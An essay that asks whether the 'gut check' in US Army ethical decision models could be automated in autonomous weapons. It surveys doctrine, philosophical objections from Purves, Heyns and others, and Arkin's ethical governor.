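# Can the "Gut Check" in Military Ethical Reasoning Be Automated in Autonomous Weapons?

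## The gut check in Army ethics training, and what an autonomous weapon is

In some of the ethics training that US soldiers receive, a gut check is a test of whether a course of action feels right. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engineers have tried to design weapons that reason about right and wrong roughly as the Army teaches soldiers to. Most of what the Army teaches, which is to find the rules, compare the options and pick the best one, looks like something a programmer could write down, but the gut check does not. Some people conclude that no machine could perform it. Others think a weapon could act ethically without it, and still others expect machines to learn moral intuition, meaning judgments of right or wrong that come quickly and without conscious reasoning. A person who works alongside the weapon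 might also be able to do the gut check instead.

All of these positions depend on what the test is, and the Army's training material is rather loose about that.

### Where the test sits in a soldier's reasoning

The Army's 1999 leadership manual presented ethical reasoning as four steps. Kem (2006) lists them in *The Use of the “Ethical Triangle” in Military Ethical Decision Making*. The soldier defines the problem, learns the relevant rules, develops and evaluates courses of action, and chooses the course that best represents Army values (loyalty, duty, respect, selfless service, honor, integrity and personal courage). Kem, who taught at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described this process as the Army's current doctrine, its official guidance on how to operate and lead.

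The four steps leave much unspecified, especially how to evaluate a course of action. The U.S. Army's *Moral and Ethical Issues* (2005), a training circular for chaplains, gives more detail. The soldier first states the problem in everyday language, as a question about the right thing to do given certain facts, and then looks for the laws, regulations and standing procedures that apply. Sometimes the reasoning can stop there, because a clear reading of a regulation resolves what had looked like an ethical problem. If it doesn't, the soldier draws up courses of action, perhaps with a mentor or a peer, and asks practical questions about each: Would I decide the same way if the whole story went public tomorrow? Am I gaining an unfair advantage? Does this deceive anyone? The soldier then considers the Army values and some broader principles, including the Golden Rule, the prevention of unnecessary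 harm and respect for the distinction between combatants and noncombatants.

None of those questions is about how the action feels. The publicity question comes closest, since a soldier who imagines tomorrow's headlines will probably notice some discomfort, but that discomfort is only a by-product of answering the question.

The gut check appears by name in a handout for a 2021 leadership conference at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The handout, *The Ethical Decision-Making Model*, is by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It adapts a book by the ethics writer Rushworth Kidder and has nine steps. At the fourth step, the user applies four tests to check whether a choice is plainly wrong. They ask whether it is illegal or against community norms, whether thinking about doing it makes them uneasy (the gut check), whether they could accept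 it going viral or appearing on the front page of the *New York Times*, and whether they could let their role models know of it. A choice that fails one of these tests "may be" a wrong decision, so unease is evidence against a choice but does not settle the matter.

The gut check comes before the steps that deal with conflicts between two good things, such as truth and loyalty. In those later steps, the user ranks values and then applies one of three principles: the greatest good for the greatest number, a rule that could bind everyone, or the Golden Rule. The gut has no stated role there. In this model, it guards against wrongs that a person might otherwise talk himself into. The model gives little support to the hope that the gut will settle terrible choices in war.

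According to second-hand accounts, the last test of a course of action in the Army's *Soldier's Guide* is also a gut check, in which soldiers consider whether the action feels right. This version matters most for weapons because the roboticist Ronald Arkin drew on the Army's process when he designed software to restrain an armed robot. It differs slightly from the West Point version. A soldier who feels nothing about a plan has no unease to report and so passes the West Point check, but can hardly claim that the plan feels right, as the *Soldier's Guide* requires.

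Sources outside the Army place the gut check at different points in the reasoning process. Herbert (2021), in *Moral Reasoning in Seven Questions*, puts it first. Herbert, a retired Navy captain who teaches ethics at the US Naval Academy, wants officers to notice when a choice is not routine and needs deliberate thought. He names three alerts: the situation is new, it involves conflicting obligations, or the gut reacts. He considers the gut the most reliable of these. The officer then works through questions about time, duties, consequences and what a good person would do, without consulting the gut again. Herbert ends by warning that people under pressure too readily trust gut intuition over disciplined reasoning. A 2024 article on ClearanceJobs, a news and careers site for people with security clearances, instead makes "check your gut" the eighth and last step.

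An alarm at the start of ethical reasoning has to pick out the event that calls for thought from an ordinary stream of events, before anyone has proposed an action, whereas a veto at the end judges a finished proposal. The alarm may well be harder for a machine, because the designer cannot list in advance the situations that should trigger it.

### Which models are official

Kem criticized the 1999 model for helping least where soldiers most needed help. The manual told leaders that Army values are compatible in the vast majority of cases, but Kem sees a real dilemma as a clash between two of them. He also thought that learning the rules should not come before identifying the possible actions. His replacement, the "ethical triangle", has the soldier test each option against principles (what rules exist, and what are my obligations?), consequences (who wins and who loses?) and virtues (what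 would a virtuous person do?). He offers two aids for the virtue test: what would my mom think, and what if this showed up on the front page of the newspaper? West Point teaches similar questions as tests separate from the gut check. Kem uses them only to test options against virtues. He had no interest in adding a gut check, and he never has the soldier ask whether an option causes unease.

The staff college still uses the triangle. Blanding (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Complexity*, applies it only to options that the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a force may use its weapons) allow. He gives character the most weight of the three corners. He wants units to build it by repetition, using short, realistic scenarios followed by reviews that cover ethics as well as tactics.

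The U.S. Army's *Moral Leadership* (2020), a pamphlet from the Army's chaplains, is the most recent official document in this group. Where the law and the rules of engagement give no clear course, leaders are to decide in line with the moral parts of the Army ethic. The pamphlet offers three perspectives for doing so: virtue, agreed values and rules, and the greatest good for the greatest number. These are the corners of Kem's triangle under other names. A soldier's personal convictions may supply motivation, but in official decisions they have to align with the Army ethic, so a strong gut feeling that something is right has no authority of its own when it conflicts with the institution's values. The pamphlet is placed under the Army's leadership doctrine, ADP 6-22. In the part of that doctrine quoted by Wiggins (2026), the closest thing to a gut check is conscience. That part defines a leader's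 character as their "true nature guided by their conscience", which describes the person and includes no procedural step for consulting conscience.

| Model | What the user tests a choice against | Gut check? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership manual, 1999 | Relevant rules, Army values | No | Official doctrine in its day |
| Chaplains' circular, 2005 | Rules, practical questions, Army values, moral principles | No | Official training publication |
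| Ethical triangle, 2006 onward | Principles, consequences, virtues | No | Proposal by staff-college teachers |
| Moral leadership pamphlet, 2020 | Virtue, values and rules, greatest good | Not among its three perspectives | Official guidance, subordinate to doctrine |
| West Point conference model, 2021 | Law and norms, unease, publicity, role models | Yes | Conference handout |
| Naval Academy seven questions, 2021 | Obligations, consequences, what a good person would do | Only as an opening alarm | Article by a professor |

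MITRE's *Ethical Battlefield*, a companion sheet from the same West Point conference, says there are numerous models and advises the reader to pick one and practise with it until ethical choices become a habit. This is sensible advice for a cadet, but less useful to an engineer who wants to know what the Army requires. The official texts in the table do not require a gut check, so an engineer who leaves it out of a weapon departs only from a training aid. Whether the weapon then lacks something it needs is an ethical question that doctrine does not answer.

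### Three things the phrase can mean

People use "gut check" to mean a feeling of unease, a quick judgment based on experience, or a test of one's own character. A good soldier who is performing well will get the same answer from all three, which is probably why trainers seldom distinguish between them.

People feel unease in the body, as a churning stomach or a tight throat, before they have reasoned about it. Herbert borrows Kidder's comparison to a diver crossing a thermocline, the boundary between warm and cold water, which the diver cannot see but feels at once. Some Army writers think such feelings are at the centre of morality. Sevcik, in *Moral Intuition and the Professional Military Ethic*, argues that commanders who understand the role of emotion will train their soldiers better, and that the Army should turn away from case studies and decision procedures, which he thinks lead to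 moral relativism. Other trainers treat feeling as something to manage. A training sheet from the Defense Department's equal opportunity institute, DEOMI (2023), recommends "affect labeling", or putting one's feelings into words, as one way to limit the damage that stress does to ethical decisions. If unease is the essence of the gut check, a machine needs feelings to perform it, or at least an internal state that serves the same function.

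Fast judgment need not involve any feeling. Herbert's example is a sailor who never considers stealing a missing roommate's twenty dollars, because years of practice have built what Herbert calls muscle memory for doing the right thing. An experienced sergeant who looks at a checkpoint and knows that something is wrong may also be calm. Such judgment depends on having seen enough cases and on the new case resembling them. It can fail badly when the person has too few facts. In 1988 the captain of the USS *Dubuque*, an officer with an excellent record, came upon a boat of Vietnamese refugees and, feeling pressed for time, ordered a quick look without boarding. He concluded that about 60 people had sailed for a week and were making good progress, so he gave them supplies for seven more days and left. As Herbert tells it, there were 90 people aboard, the engine had failed, they had been at sea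 for 17 days and 20 of them were already dead. Another 30 died before fishermen found the boat 19 days later. Herbert blames haste and believes ten more minutes of inspection would have revealed most of the truth. Of the three meanings, fast judgment sounds most like what a trained computer system does, which also depends on past cases.

In ordinary American speech, a gut check is often a test of a person's nerve, and the military use keeps some of that meaning. The chaplains' circular, in a passage under the heading U.S. Army's *Ethical Problems and the Ethical Reasoning Process*, starts with the soldier who knows the right thing to do and is tempted to do otherwise. Herbert calls this a test of integrity and distinguishes it from a dilemma, in which right and wrong are unclear. He uses the example of Lieutenant Michael Murphy, whose reconnaissance team in Afghanistan met three unarmed goatherds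 in 2005. According to the mission's one survivor, Murphy saw plainly that killing them would be wrong, and also that letting them go could get him and his men killed. He did not need intuition to detect the wrong, so the test was whether he would act on what he knew.

Some character tests are milder and more reflective. DEOMI has the decision maker ask what a respected person would say about the choice and how it reflects on the unit and on oneself. ClearanceJobs gives character its own step, two steps before the gut check, which suggests that the two are meant to be different. It is hard to say what a machine would need to pass such a test. Temptation and fear of death are not obviously problems for software, which could be an advantage. But the test also assumes someone with a self to protect, who will have to live with the choice and answer for it.

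Judging an act by rules, by outcomes and by values can lead to very different conclusions, as a routine piece of Army paperwork shows. Sergeants write evaluation reports on the soldiers under them, including their height and weight. False entries were enough of a problem that *Dishonest Evaluations* (Minyard, 2017), a paper for the Army's Sergeants Major Academy, analysed them in all three ways.

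Suppose a platoon sergeant is about to sign the report on a squad leader, a friend and a fine soldier who has gained weight since a knee injury. The figures on the form meet the standard, but the sergeant doesn't believe them. He feels no unease about signing, because he has let such figures stand for years and the discomfort wore off long ago. If anything, he would feel bad about spoiling a friend's promotion. Judging by unease alone, he would sign. But he also notices that the form lists the squad leader as an inch taller than last year, which brings him within the limit because the Army allows taller soldiers more weight. From experience, he suspects a clerical error or a clumsy fix, and either way he should hold the form and measure the man again. He then asks himself whether he is willing to be a sergeant who signs a number he thinks is false. He isn't, even if no promotion board would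 ever notice, so he refuses to sign and tells his friend why.

The same man with the same form gets three different answers: sign, wait, and refuse. A newly promoted sergeant might get a different set, since his unease would not yet have dulled and he would not yet have learned to spot altered forms. The case hardly needs a gut check, because the West Point honor code's first rule of thumb, which MITRE reproduces, settles it. That rule is to consider whether an action attempts to deceive anyone. When a rule fits a case that well, a gut check adds nothing except, perhaps, the motivation to obey it.

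### Autonomous weapons, the loop and the law

An autonomous weapon is one that selects its own targets. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot chooses what it hits, even if computers do most of the flying. Neither is a missile that homes in on a ship a sailor has selected. Some weapons that have long been in service do qualify when crews run them in automatic mode. In that mode, the Phalanx gun on Navy ships can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and fire. The mode exists because a human crew would often be too slow.

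Here, "autonomous" has the roboticist's meaning, which is that people have delegated a decision to a machine and programmed it beforehand. Philosophers tend to require more, reserving the word for beings that govern themselves by reasons of their own. Like a private, the weapon does not choose its war or its mission. A weapon can therefore be fully autonomous without being a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does.

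Military writers describe the human role by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. A person in the loop selects each target. A person on the loop supervises while the weapon selects targets, and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires with nobody in a position to intervene. The terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself, since the same gun may run one way in a crowded strait and another way under attack. The arrangement also determines when a human gut check could take place. Someone in the loop can do one for every target, but someone on the loop can do one only if she notices the problem in time. If nobody is in either position, any gut check has to come before activation, when the particular target is still unknown. US policy on human judgment over the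 use of force is largely about which of these arrangements is acceptable.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war and applies to an attack whether a person or a machine selects the target. Two of its duties recur throughout the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to target combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

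An ammunition truck parked beside a clinic is a military objective, so distinction permits an attack on the truck but not on the clinic. Proportionality concerns the people in the clinic whom the explosion would probably kill. Their deaths may well be excessive if the truck is one of hundreds, but perhaps not if its shells are about to reach guns that are firing on a town. Distinction mainly requires recognising what a thing is, which can be hard in dust and smoke. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the law supplies no common unit for the two. The rules of engagement may be stricter than either principle, for instance by forbidding any strike within a set distance of a medical building.

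All of this falls under knowing the rules, one of the Army's four steps. A soldier who finds the strike lawful and within his orders can still ask how it feels. Unease may give him a reason to hold fire, but a feeling of rightness cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

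## The view that the gut check cannot be automated

Many people doubt that a machine could balk at a lawful strike as a soldier can. Some say that a machine has no feelings to consult, and others say that nobody can write moral judgment down as rules. Some philosophers would object even to a weapon that always picked the right target, either because it would not act for moral reasons or because they think that anyone who kills owes the victim a human decision.

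The argument about written rules applies only to weapons built in a particular way. If sound, the arguments about feeling, moral reasons and the victim would apply to any machine that is not something close to a person. Only the arguments about feeling and rules are strictly about whether a machine could perform the gut check, while the rest are about whether having a machine perform it would be good enough.

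### A machine has no feelings to consult

The simplest argument takes the phrase at its word:

1. To do a gut check is to notice how a course of action feels.
2. A machine feels nothing.
3. So a machine cannot do a gut check.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wrote in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that decisions over life and death in armed conflict may require compassion and intuition, which fallible humans might possess and robots definitely do not. He also saw some advantage in a robot's lack of feeling, since it would be free of feelings such as revenge, panic, spite and fear.

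Few people would dispute that today's weapons feel nothing. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches an area for enemy radars and destroys those it finds, is presumably not conscious. Whether a future machine could be conscious depends on what consciousness is, which philosophers have not settled.

The premise that a gut check consists in noticing a feeling is easier to attack. The sergeant who senses trouble at a checkpoint may be quite calm. And where the gut check does involve a feeling, an army may care only about its effects. Unease interrupts a soldier's plan and makes him reluctant to carry on. It can also draw his attention to something he had seen but not weighed, such as a child's bicycle outside the house he is about to shell. A weapon that feels nothing might similarly contain a signal that halts an attack whenever the scene resembles those at which decent soldiers balk.

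Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, think it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities, such as empathy, that are indispensable in human moral decisions. But a capacity can be indispensable to humans because of how humans happen to work, and a machine may not need it, just as radar can find a ship at night without eyes.

This reply is more convincing about the interruption than about the reluctance. A signal in software stops an attack because an engineer connected it to the trigger, and another engineer, or an intruder, can disconnect it. In *The Morality of Autonomous Robots*, the philosophers Johnson and Axinn (2013) doubt that a machine could override its own software, whereas a soldier can refuse an order to commit an atrocity and sometimes has a duty to. A commander cannot simply disconnect a soldier's unease. Armies have had a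 good deal of success in getting soldiers to ignore it, so the difference is one of degree, though still real.

If the feeling itself is essential, the argument rules out every machine that lacks feelings, but if only the feeling's effects matter, it rules out only machines without a good substitute for it.

### A special human access to moral truth

Some people believe a gut feeling is more than a bodily signal. On a common religious view, conscience puts a person in touch with a moral order they did not invent, and a machine has no such contact. If so, no machine could perform the gut check, however well it imitated human behaviour.

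Gerras and Hill, two professors at the Army War College, reject this as a basis for military policy in their essay *Meat Versus Machines*. They want the United States to invest in AI that could make lethal decisions under high uncertainty, and they think an unexamined faith in human intuition stands in the way. They distinguish three meanings of intuition: metaphysical intuition, which is access to truth through a spiritual source; evolved gut feelings; and the quick judgment of experts.

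Gerras and Hill object that no comparison of human and machine decisions could ever lead someone to give up this metaphysical intuition, and that an untestable belief is no argument against investing in AI. They do not try to refute the intuition itself. Their objection seems right about research budgets, but it is weaker against the belief, since a claim that no experiment can test may still be true. No experiment can test whether civilians' lives matter, for example, yet an army should still assume that they do. Gerras and Hill acknowledge that religious belief affects people's views on whether to build such weapons. Their own rule for researchers, "We must assume that we are not special", is also a working assumption, although a sensible one for people whose job is to find out what machines can do.

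They grant that humans have evolved gut feelings and that machines lack them, but argue that it is a mistake to require a machine to reach an end the way humans do. They cite John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought that AI should be judged by how well it serves human goals. This is the smoke-detector reply applied to military decisions in general.

Comparing human and machine judgment requires an agreed measure of success. Investigators can often establish afterwards whether a building held a command post, so an army could compare its officers with its software on a thousand such cases. But physical evidence cannot show investigators whether it was wrong to strike the building. Gerras and Hill give good grounds for doubting that humans will always be better at judging the facts of war. They offer much less on whether a machine could be better at judging right and wrong, where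 people disagree about the answers that would be used to score it.

### Moral judgment as something nobody can write down

The best-known attempt to show that no machine could exercise moral judgment comes from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They were dissatisfied with objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could remove, such as complaints about poor sensors. They also wanted objections that would not count equally against driverless cars. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, puts the first of their two arguments roughly like this:

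1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgment.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Codifying ethical judgment quickly becomes difficult in practice. A programmer might begin with the rule that a weapon must never fire on a medic. But a medic who joins an assault loses his protection, so the programmer adds an exception for medics who shoot. Medics may lawfully shoot to defend their patients, though, so that exception needs its own exception, and someone must then specify how the weapon can recognize from the air that a medic is defending a patient.

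The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that such revisions never end. However subtle the code, he wrote, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. On this account, something very like a gut check reveals the flaw in the code. Jonathan Dancy, whom Purves and colleagues also enlist, went further and held that moral judgment does not use general principles at all, because it is always about the particular case. Many philosophers who accept principles still think that applying them takes judgment that the principles cannot supply. Even Mill, a utilitarian, thought that nobody could frame rules of conduct that never needed exceptions.

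The difficulty extends to the law. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) points out that computer commands are extremely concrete, while a rule such as "treat people with respect" implies countless smaller rules that nobody has listed. The laws of war lie in between, and some of them permit things while others forbid or require them. Schieman recalls that as a child he easily saw that his parents' orders bound him differently from the rules of a game he had chosen to play. Such differences are obvious to people but may be very hard to represent in a machine. Soldiers who break the law of armed conflict nearly always understand what it required of them, an achievement that Schieman thinks machines had generally not matched when he wrote. He treats whether they ever will as an empirical question.

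The best reply to Purves and colleagues is that a machine does not need the list. Danaher says that they spend little time defending the premise that it does, and that machine learning offers a way around it. Engineers can show a system many scenes with people's verdicts on them, and the system adjusts its internal numbers until its own verdicts match, so nobody has to write a line about medics. Danaher adds that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer, which would not require anyone to state moral principles either. The philosopher Zac Cogley makes a similar criticism in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, saying that the picture of robots as followers of pre-programmed rules is out of date.

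Purves and colleagues cite some support for their premise from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI. He argued that a computer must work from a discrete list of instructions and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. A trained network does run on instructions, and its millions of numbers could be called a code. But McDowell and Dancy had a different kind of code in mind. They deny that anyone could state morality as principles that a person could read and apply. Excluding every machine requires the much stronger claim that no computation could match the verdicts of a sound moral judge. The endless exceptions for medics don't establish that claim, and anyone who makes it also has to explain what a human brain does that no computation could imitate.

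Purves and colleagues accept that they might be mistaken, but insist that if they are right, their argument applies to all future machines, and indeed "in every possible world where there are minds and morality." Danaher answers that the premises are too uncertain to support such a conclusion. He finds it somewhat plausible, but not certain, that nobody can codify moral judgment, and he notes that people who say AI can never do something tend to be proved wrong.

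Danaher is more convincing in this exchange. The argument is a serious obstacle to a weapon that follows a written moral code. It does not rule out a weapon that learns moral judgments from examples, although such a weapon could also learn bad ones.

### Practical wisdom

If moral judgment does not consist in following rules, it must consist in something else. Purves and colleagues don't commit themselves on what that is. Among the candidates they mention are consciousness and practical wisdom, which is Aristotle's phronesis, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for. The argument from practical wisdom is an old one about people that critics of autonomous weapons have turned on machines:

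1. In a situation that nobody planned for, acting well depends on noticing which details matter morally.
2. People notice the right details because long practice has taught them to care about the right things.
3. A machine does not care about anything.
4. So a machine cannot have practical wisdom.

Machine learning alone does not answer this argument, because the argument does not depend on machines following written rules. It applies particularly well to war, where an enemy makes his own choices and tries to be unpredictable, so a soldier constantly meets situations that his instructors did not describe. Thomas Aquinas thought that war called for a special military form of practical wisdom.

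Army trainers still work on something like this assumption. In 2025 Blanding urged units to build character by repetition, much as Aristotle recommended. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) worries mainly that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgment. Part of Filler's argument is that reliability is not moral judgment, since a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still do harm when their assumptions no longer hold. An algorithm trained in cities may reliably flag certain behaviour as hostile, but the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life in the countryside. Filler also writes that machines do not seek revenge "but neither can they recognize mercy", and concludes that commanders must accept that nobody can automate ethical judgment. This argument draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that moral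 judgment is a capacity people develop and maintain through practice. The same view underlies the worry about moral deskilling, the loss of judgment in people who leave decisions to machines.

The example of the city and the countryside does not show that machines can never judge well. A sergeant who learned his trade in one country can also misread a village in another, and engineers could try to build a system that recognises unfamiliar surroundings and stops. The remark about mercy raises a more fundamental problem, because a system could presumably learn to recognise acts of mercy but would still have no wish to show mercy itself.

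So the argument depends on whether one must care about the right things to notice them. Software that reads X-rays can find tumours without caring about patients. An Aristotelian would answer that a tumour looks much the same whoever has it, while the morally important details change from case to case, and only someone who cares about the people involved will keep finding them. This is a plausible account of how humans learn to notice such details, but nobody has shown that it is the only way to learn. Training a neural network on many cases, with corrections, even looks a little like Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtue, and some engineers hope to make use of the similarity.

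A weapon with a narrow enough task may hardly need practical wisdom. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, accepts that autonomous weapons have no moral autonomy and says that they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. It treats this as compatible with developing them and gives the example of the Harpy, which attacks only one kind of target. The argument from practical wisdom is much stronger against a weapon that has to identify enemies in a crowded street.

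### The right target without the right reasons

Suppose that a machine did pick the right targets. Danaher imagines a soldier whose moral judgment is sound but who is slow and often mistaken about the facts, so that he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. A weapon that cannot use moral reasons at all gets it wrong only 5% of the time. The numbers are invented, but Purves and colleagues concede that machines might well make fewer mistakes about facts and fewer in carrying out a decision. Their second argument is meant to survive that concession:

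1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to decide for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill but cannot act for reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with deploying it, even if it always picks the right target.

The demand for right reasons comes from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, which has long required right intention. Purves and colleagues support the demand with examples of human soldiers. One is a racist who goes to war because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but who attacks only legitimate targets. Another is a sociopath whom moral considerations do not move. An army can't easily keep out every such man, but most of us would be troubled by a government that deliberately recruited large numbers of them. Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons is like sending an army of sociopaths.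 On the accounts of reasons they discuss, an agent who acts for a reason must believe that something counts in favour of the act, or at least find it salient when thinking about the act. They hold that software does neither.

Johnson and Axinn reach much the same conclusion with a shorter argument, that a machine can mimic morality but cannot be moral. If they are right, a robot that halts an attack at the proper moment has copied only a good soldier's outward behavior. This matters little if the gut check is a warning, because the copy can still give one. It matters a great deal if the gut check is a test of character, in which a soldier asks whether he is willing to be someone who does this, because on their view software can output "no" without anyone having been tested.

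An obvious reply is that no weapon acts for reasons. Filler points out that rifles and cruise missiles do not intend the harm they cause. Intent has always belonged to the people who authorise and use force, and Filler thinks this remains true when the weapon contains an algorithm.

Purves and colleagues would say that a rifle does not choose anybody. Their reasoning has an awkward implication for landmines, which they discuss. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but a more advanced mine that could tell a soldier from a child would choose its victims. It would do so without the right reasons, so they accept a moral objection to it that does not apply to the ordinary mine. They do not conclude that armies should prefer the ordinary mine, because sparing civilians is a strong reason to favor the advanced one. Still, many readers will think a theory is mistaken if it implies that giving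 a mine the ability to spare children creates any new moral objection to it.

The disagreement is over whether selecting a target amounts to deciding to kill someone. In the roboticist's sense of autonomy, the weapon carries out a decision that people delegated to it, and the killing may require no reasons beyond the commander's. This is easy to accept when a ship's crew switches a gun to automatic against incoming missiles. It is harder to accept when a commander releases a weapon into a city for a week with no idea whom it will kill, because his reasons for the mission have very little to do with any one of those deaths.

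Another reply compares machines with real soldiers. Garry Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. He says that preferring the troops for their reasons alone requires imagining ideal troops. Young assumes that acting for a bad reason is worse than acting for none, which seems right for the racist soldier but is less obvious for the sociopath. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument of Purves and colleagues as unsound.

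Their conclusion is milder than its reputation suggests. They describe the lack of right reasons as a strong consideration against autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations can outweigh, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A fall in the error rate from 20% to 5% might be enough. The objection applies to any machine that is not a moral agent, whether it runs on written rules or learned from examples. They concede the bare possibility of a machine that could emulate human moral judgment, but say it would raise deeply troubling questions, which presumably include what would entitle us to send it to war in our place.

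### The duty to deliberate before killing

Heyns's main objection in 2013 was about the person on the receiving end. He raised it on the assumption that autonomous weapons could obey the law and would save lives overall:

1. Before a human being dies at the hands of others, some human being must deliberate, decide on the killing and take on its moral cost.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody deliberates about that person's death.
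3. So killing with an autonomous weapon is wrong, even when the victim is an enemy fighter.

Heyns called this an overriding consideration, because if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can make it right. He observed that societies let machines make mechanical observations, such as line calls in sport, but keep people in charge of value judgments with grave consequences, such as court rulings. Legal systems also avoid trying people in their absence. According to UN News, he told the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" and that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation. The report he presented there also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of armed conflict implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force, which would make every death by machine decision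 arbitrary.

Others appeal to dignity. Johnson and Axinn compare a robot to a high-tech mousetrap, which they think is acceptable for killing a mouse but violates a person's dignity. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that using autonomous weapons disrespects the people they target because it violates a martial contract between human combatants. This contract gives a combatant the privilege of targeting enemy combatants, but he cannot transfer that privilege to a machine, because a machine cannot understand the value of human life.

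Heyns also wanted a person there because people can show mercy. Human soldiers can be depraved, but they can also show more grace or compassion than the law demands. He feared that if armies replace them with machines that only ever meet the legal minimum, we may be giving up hope for something better. A soldier shows the mercy Heyns wanted to preserve when he spares an enemy he could lawfully shoot, because shooting him feels wrong.

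Much lawful killing in war would fail the demand for deliberation. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and never learns who was there. A soldier under fire shoots back at a muzzle flash before thinking. Bomber crews have killed from altitudes too high for them to see a person. If each victim has a right to individual deliberation, all of these are wrong, and few critics of autonomous weapons are prepared to say so. Heyns made a much weaker demand, objecting that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". By that standard, using an autonomous weapon would be wrong where a person had time to think and nobody arranged for him to do so, but not where the weapon shoots down a missile with seconds to spare.

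Johnson and Axinn face a related difficulty because they permit defensive systems that fire on anyone who enters a prohibited zone, provided the owner has announced the zone in advance. But a machine guarding a perimeter has no more concern for dignity than one on patrol. And if fair warning makes the killing acceptable, soldiers in a declared war have arguably been warned too.

A defender of Heyns can correctly answer that somebody deliberated before the artillery fired, even if he had no particular people in mind, but the same can be true of an autonomous weapon. For Filler, humans exercise control by designing the system, limiting its use and deciding to authorise it. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes a 2018 argument by Burri that such weapons need not be sophisticated moral deliberators, as long as a conscientious officer uses them only where the weapons can identify conditions sufficient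 to make killing permissible. MacIntosh, who defends "fire-and-forget" weapons against the charge that they violate dignity, thinks there are many conditions in which using them would be morally appropriate.

Much of this argument depends on whether the robot or the person who orders it into action does the killing, a question Robert Sparrow identifies in *Robots and respect* (2016). If the person does, his relation to the victim may be no worse than a gunner's. Sparrow thinks that using these weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but he finds that the more familiar criticisms do not rule out constrained roles against particular kinds of target.

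Heyns wants a human being to deliberate, so even perfect software would not meet his objection, but using the same weapon differently might. If a person approves each target and has time to consider it, the victim gets the deliberation that Heyns asks for. An officer who releases the weapon against radars in an empty stretch of desert can think in advance about nearly everyone it could kill, but if he releases it over a city, he can deliberate only about the kinds of people it might select.

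## The view that a weapon can be made to act ethically without a gut check

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks an autonomous weapon could behave better in battle than human soldiers without needing a gut feeling. One part of its software would propose an attack. Another part, which he calls the ethical governor, would check the proposal against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and block any attack that violated them. His team had a prototype working in simulation by 2009.

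Someone who takes this view can accept that machines feel nothing and that nobody can write down the whole of morality. It may be enough to write down the part that soldiers most often violate. They also need not be enthusiastic about such weapons. Arkin (2013) says he does not advocate war or robot weapons. He thinks armies will almost inevitably use robot weapons and wants suitable restraints in place, though he accepts that public debate may end in an outright ban.

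### Better than soldiers, though not perfect

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that machines can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though he does not expect any machine to be perfect. His standard is how soldiers actually behave. Among other evidence, he cites an Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants. He would count the research a success if robots killed fewer civilians than troops would have in their place, even if the robots still made mistakes.

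He gives six reasons for optimism. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, while a soldier who waits to be sure may be killed. A robot may have better senses, including radar that sees through walls. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect, and which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources in less time. And a robot in a team with soldiers could report their violations, which might deter them.

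An army can gain two of the advantages Arkin cites by taking people off the battlefield, without taking them out of the decision. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is also in no danger, and engineers can give her the same radar. Arkin would presumably reply that distance creates its own problems. He notes that abuses have occurred with Predator and Reaper drones even though a human operator was directly in charge, and he worries that killing from the other side of the world lets people pretend that they are not killing anyone. Still, the case for handing over the decision itself depends mainly on the machine's speed and its freedom from emotion and bias.

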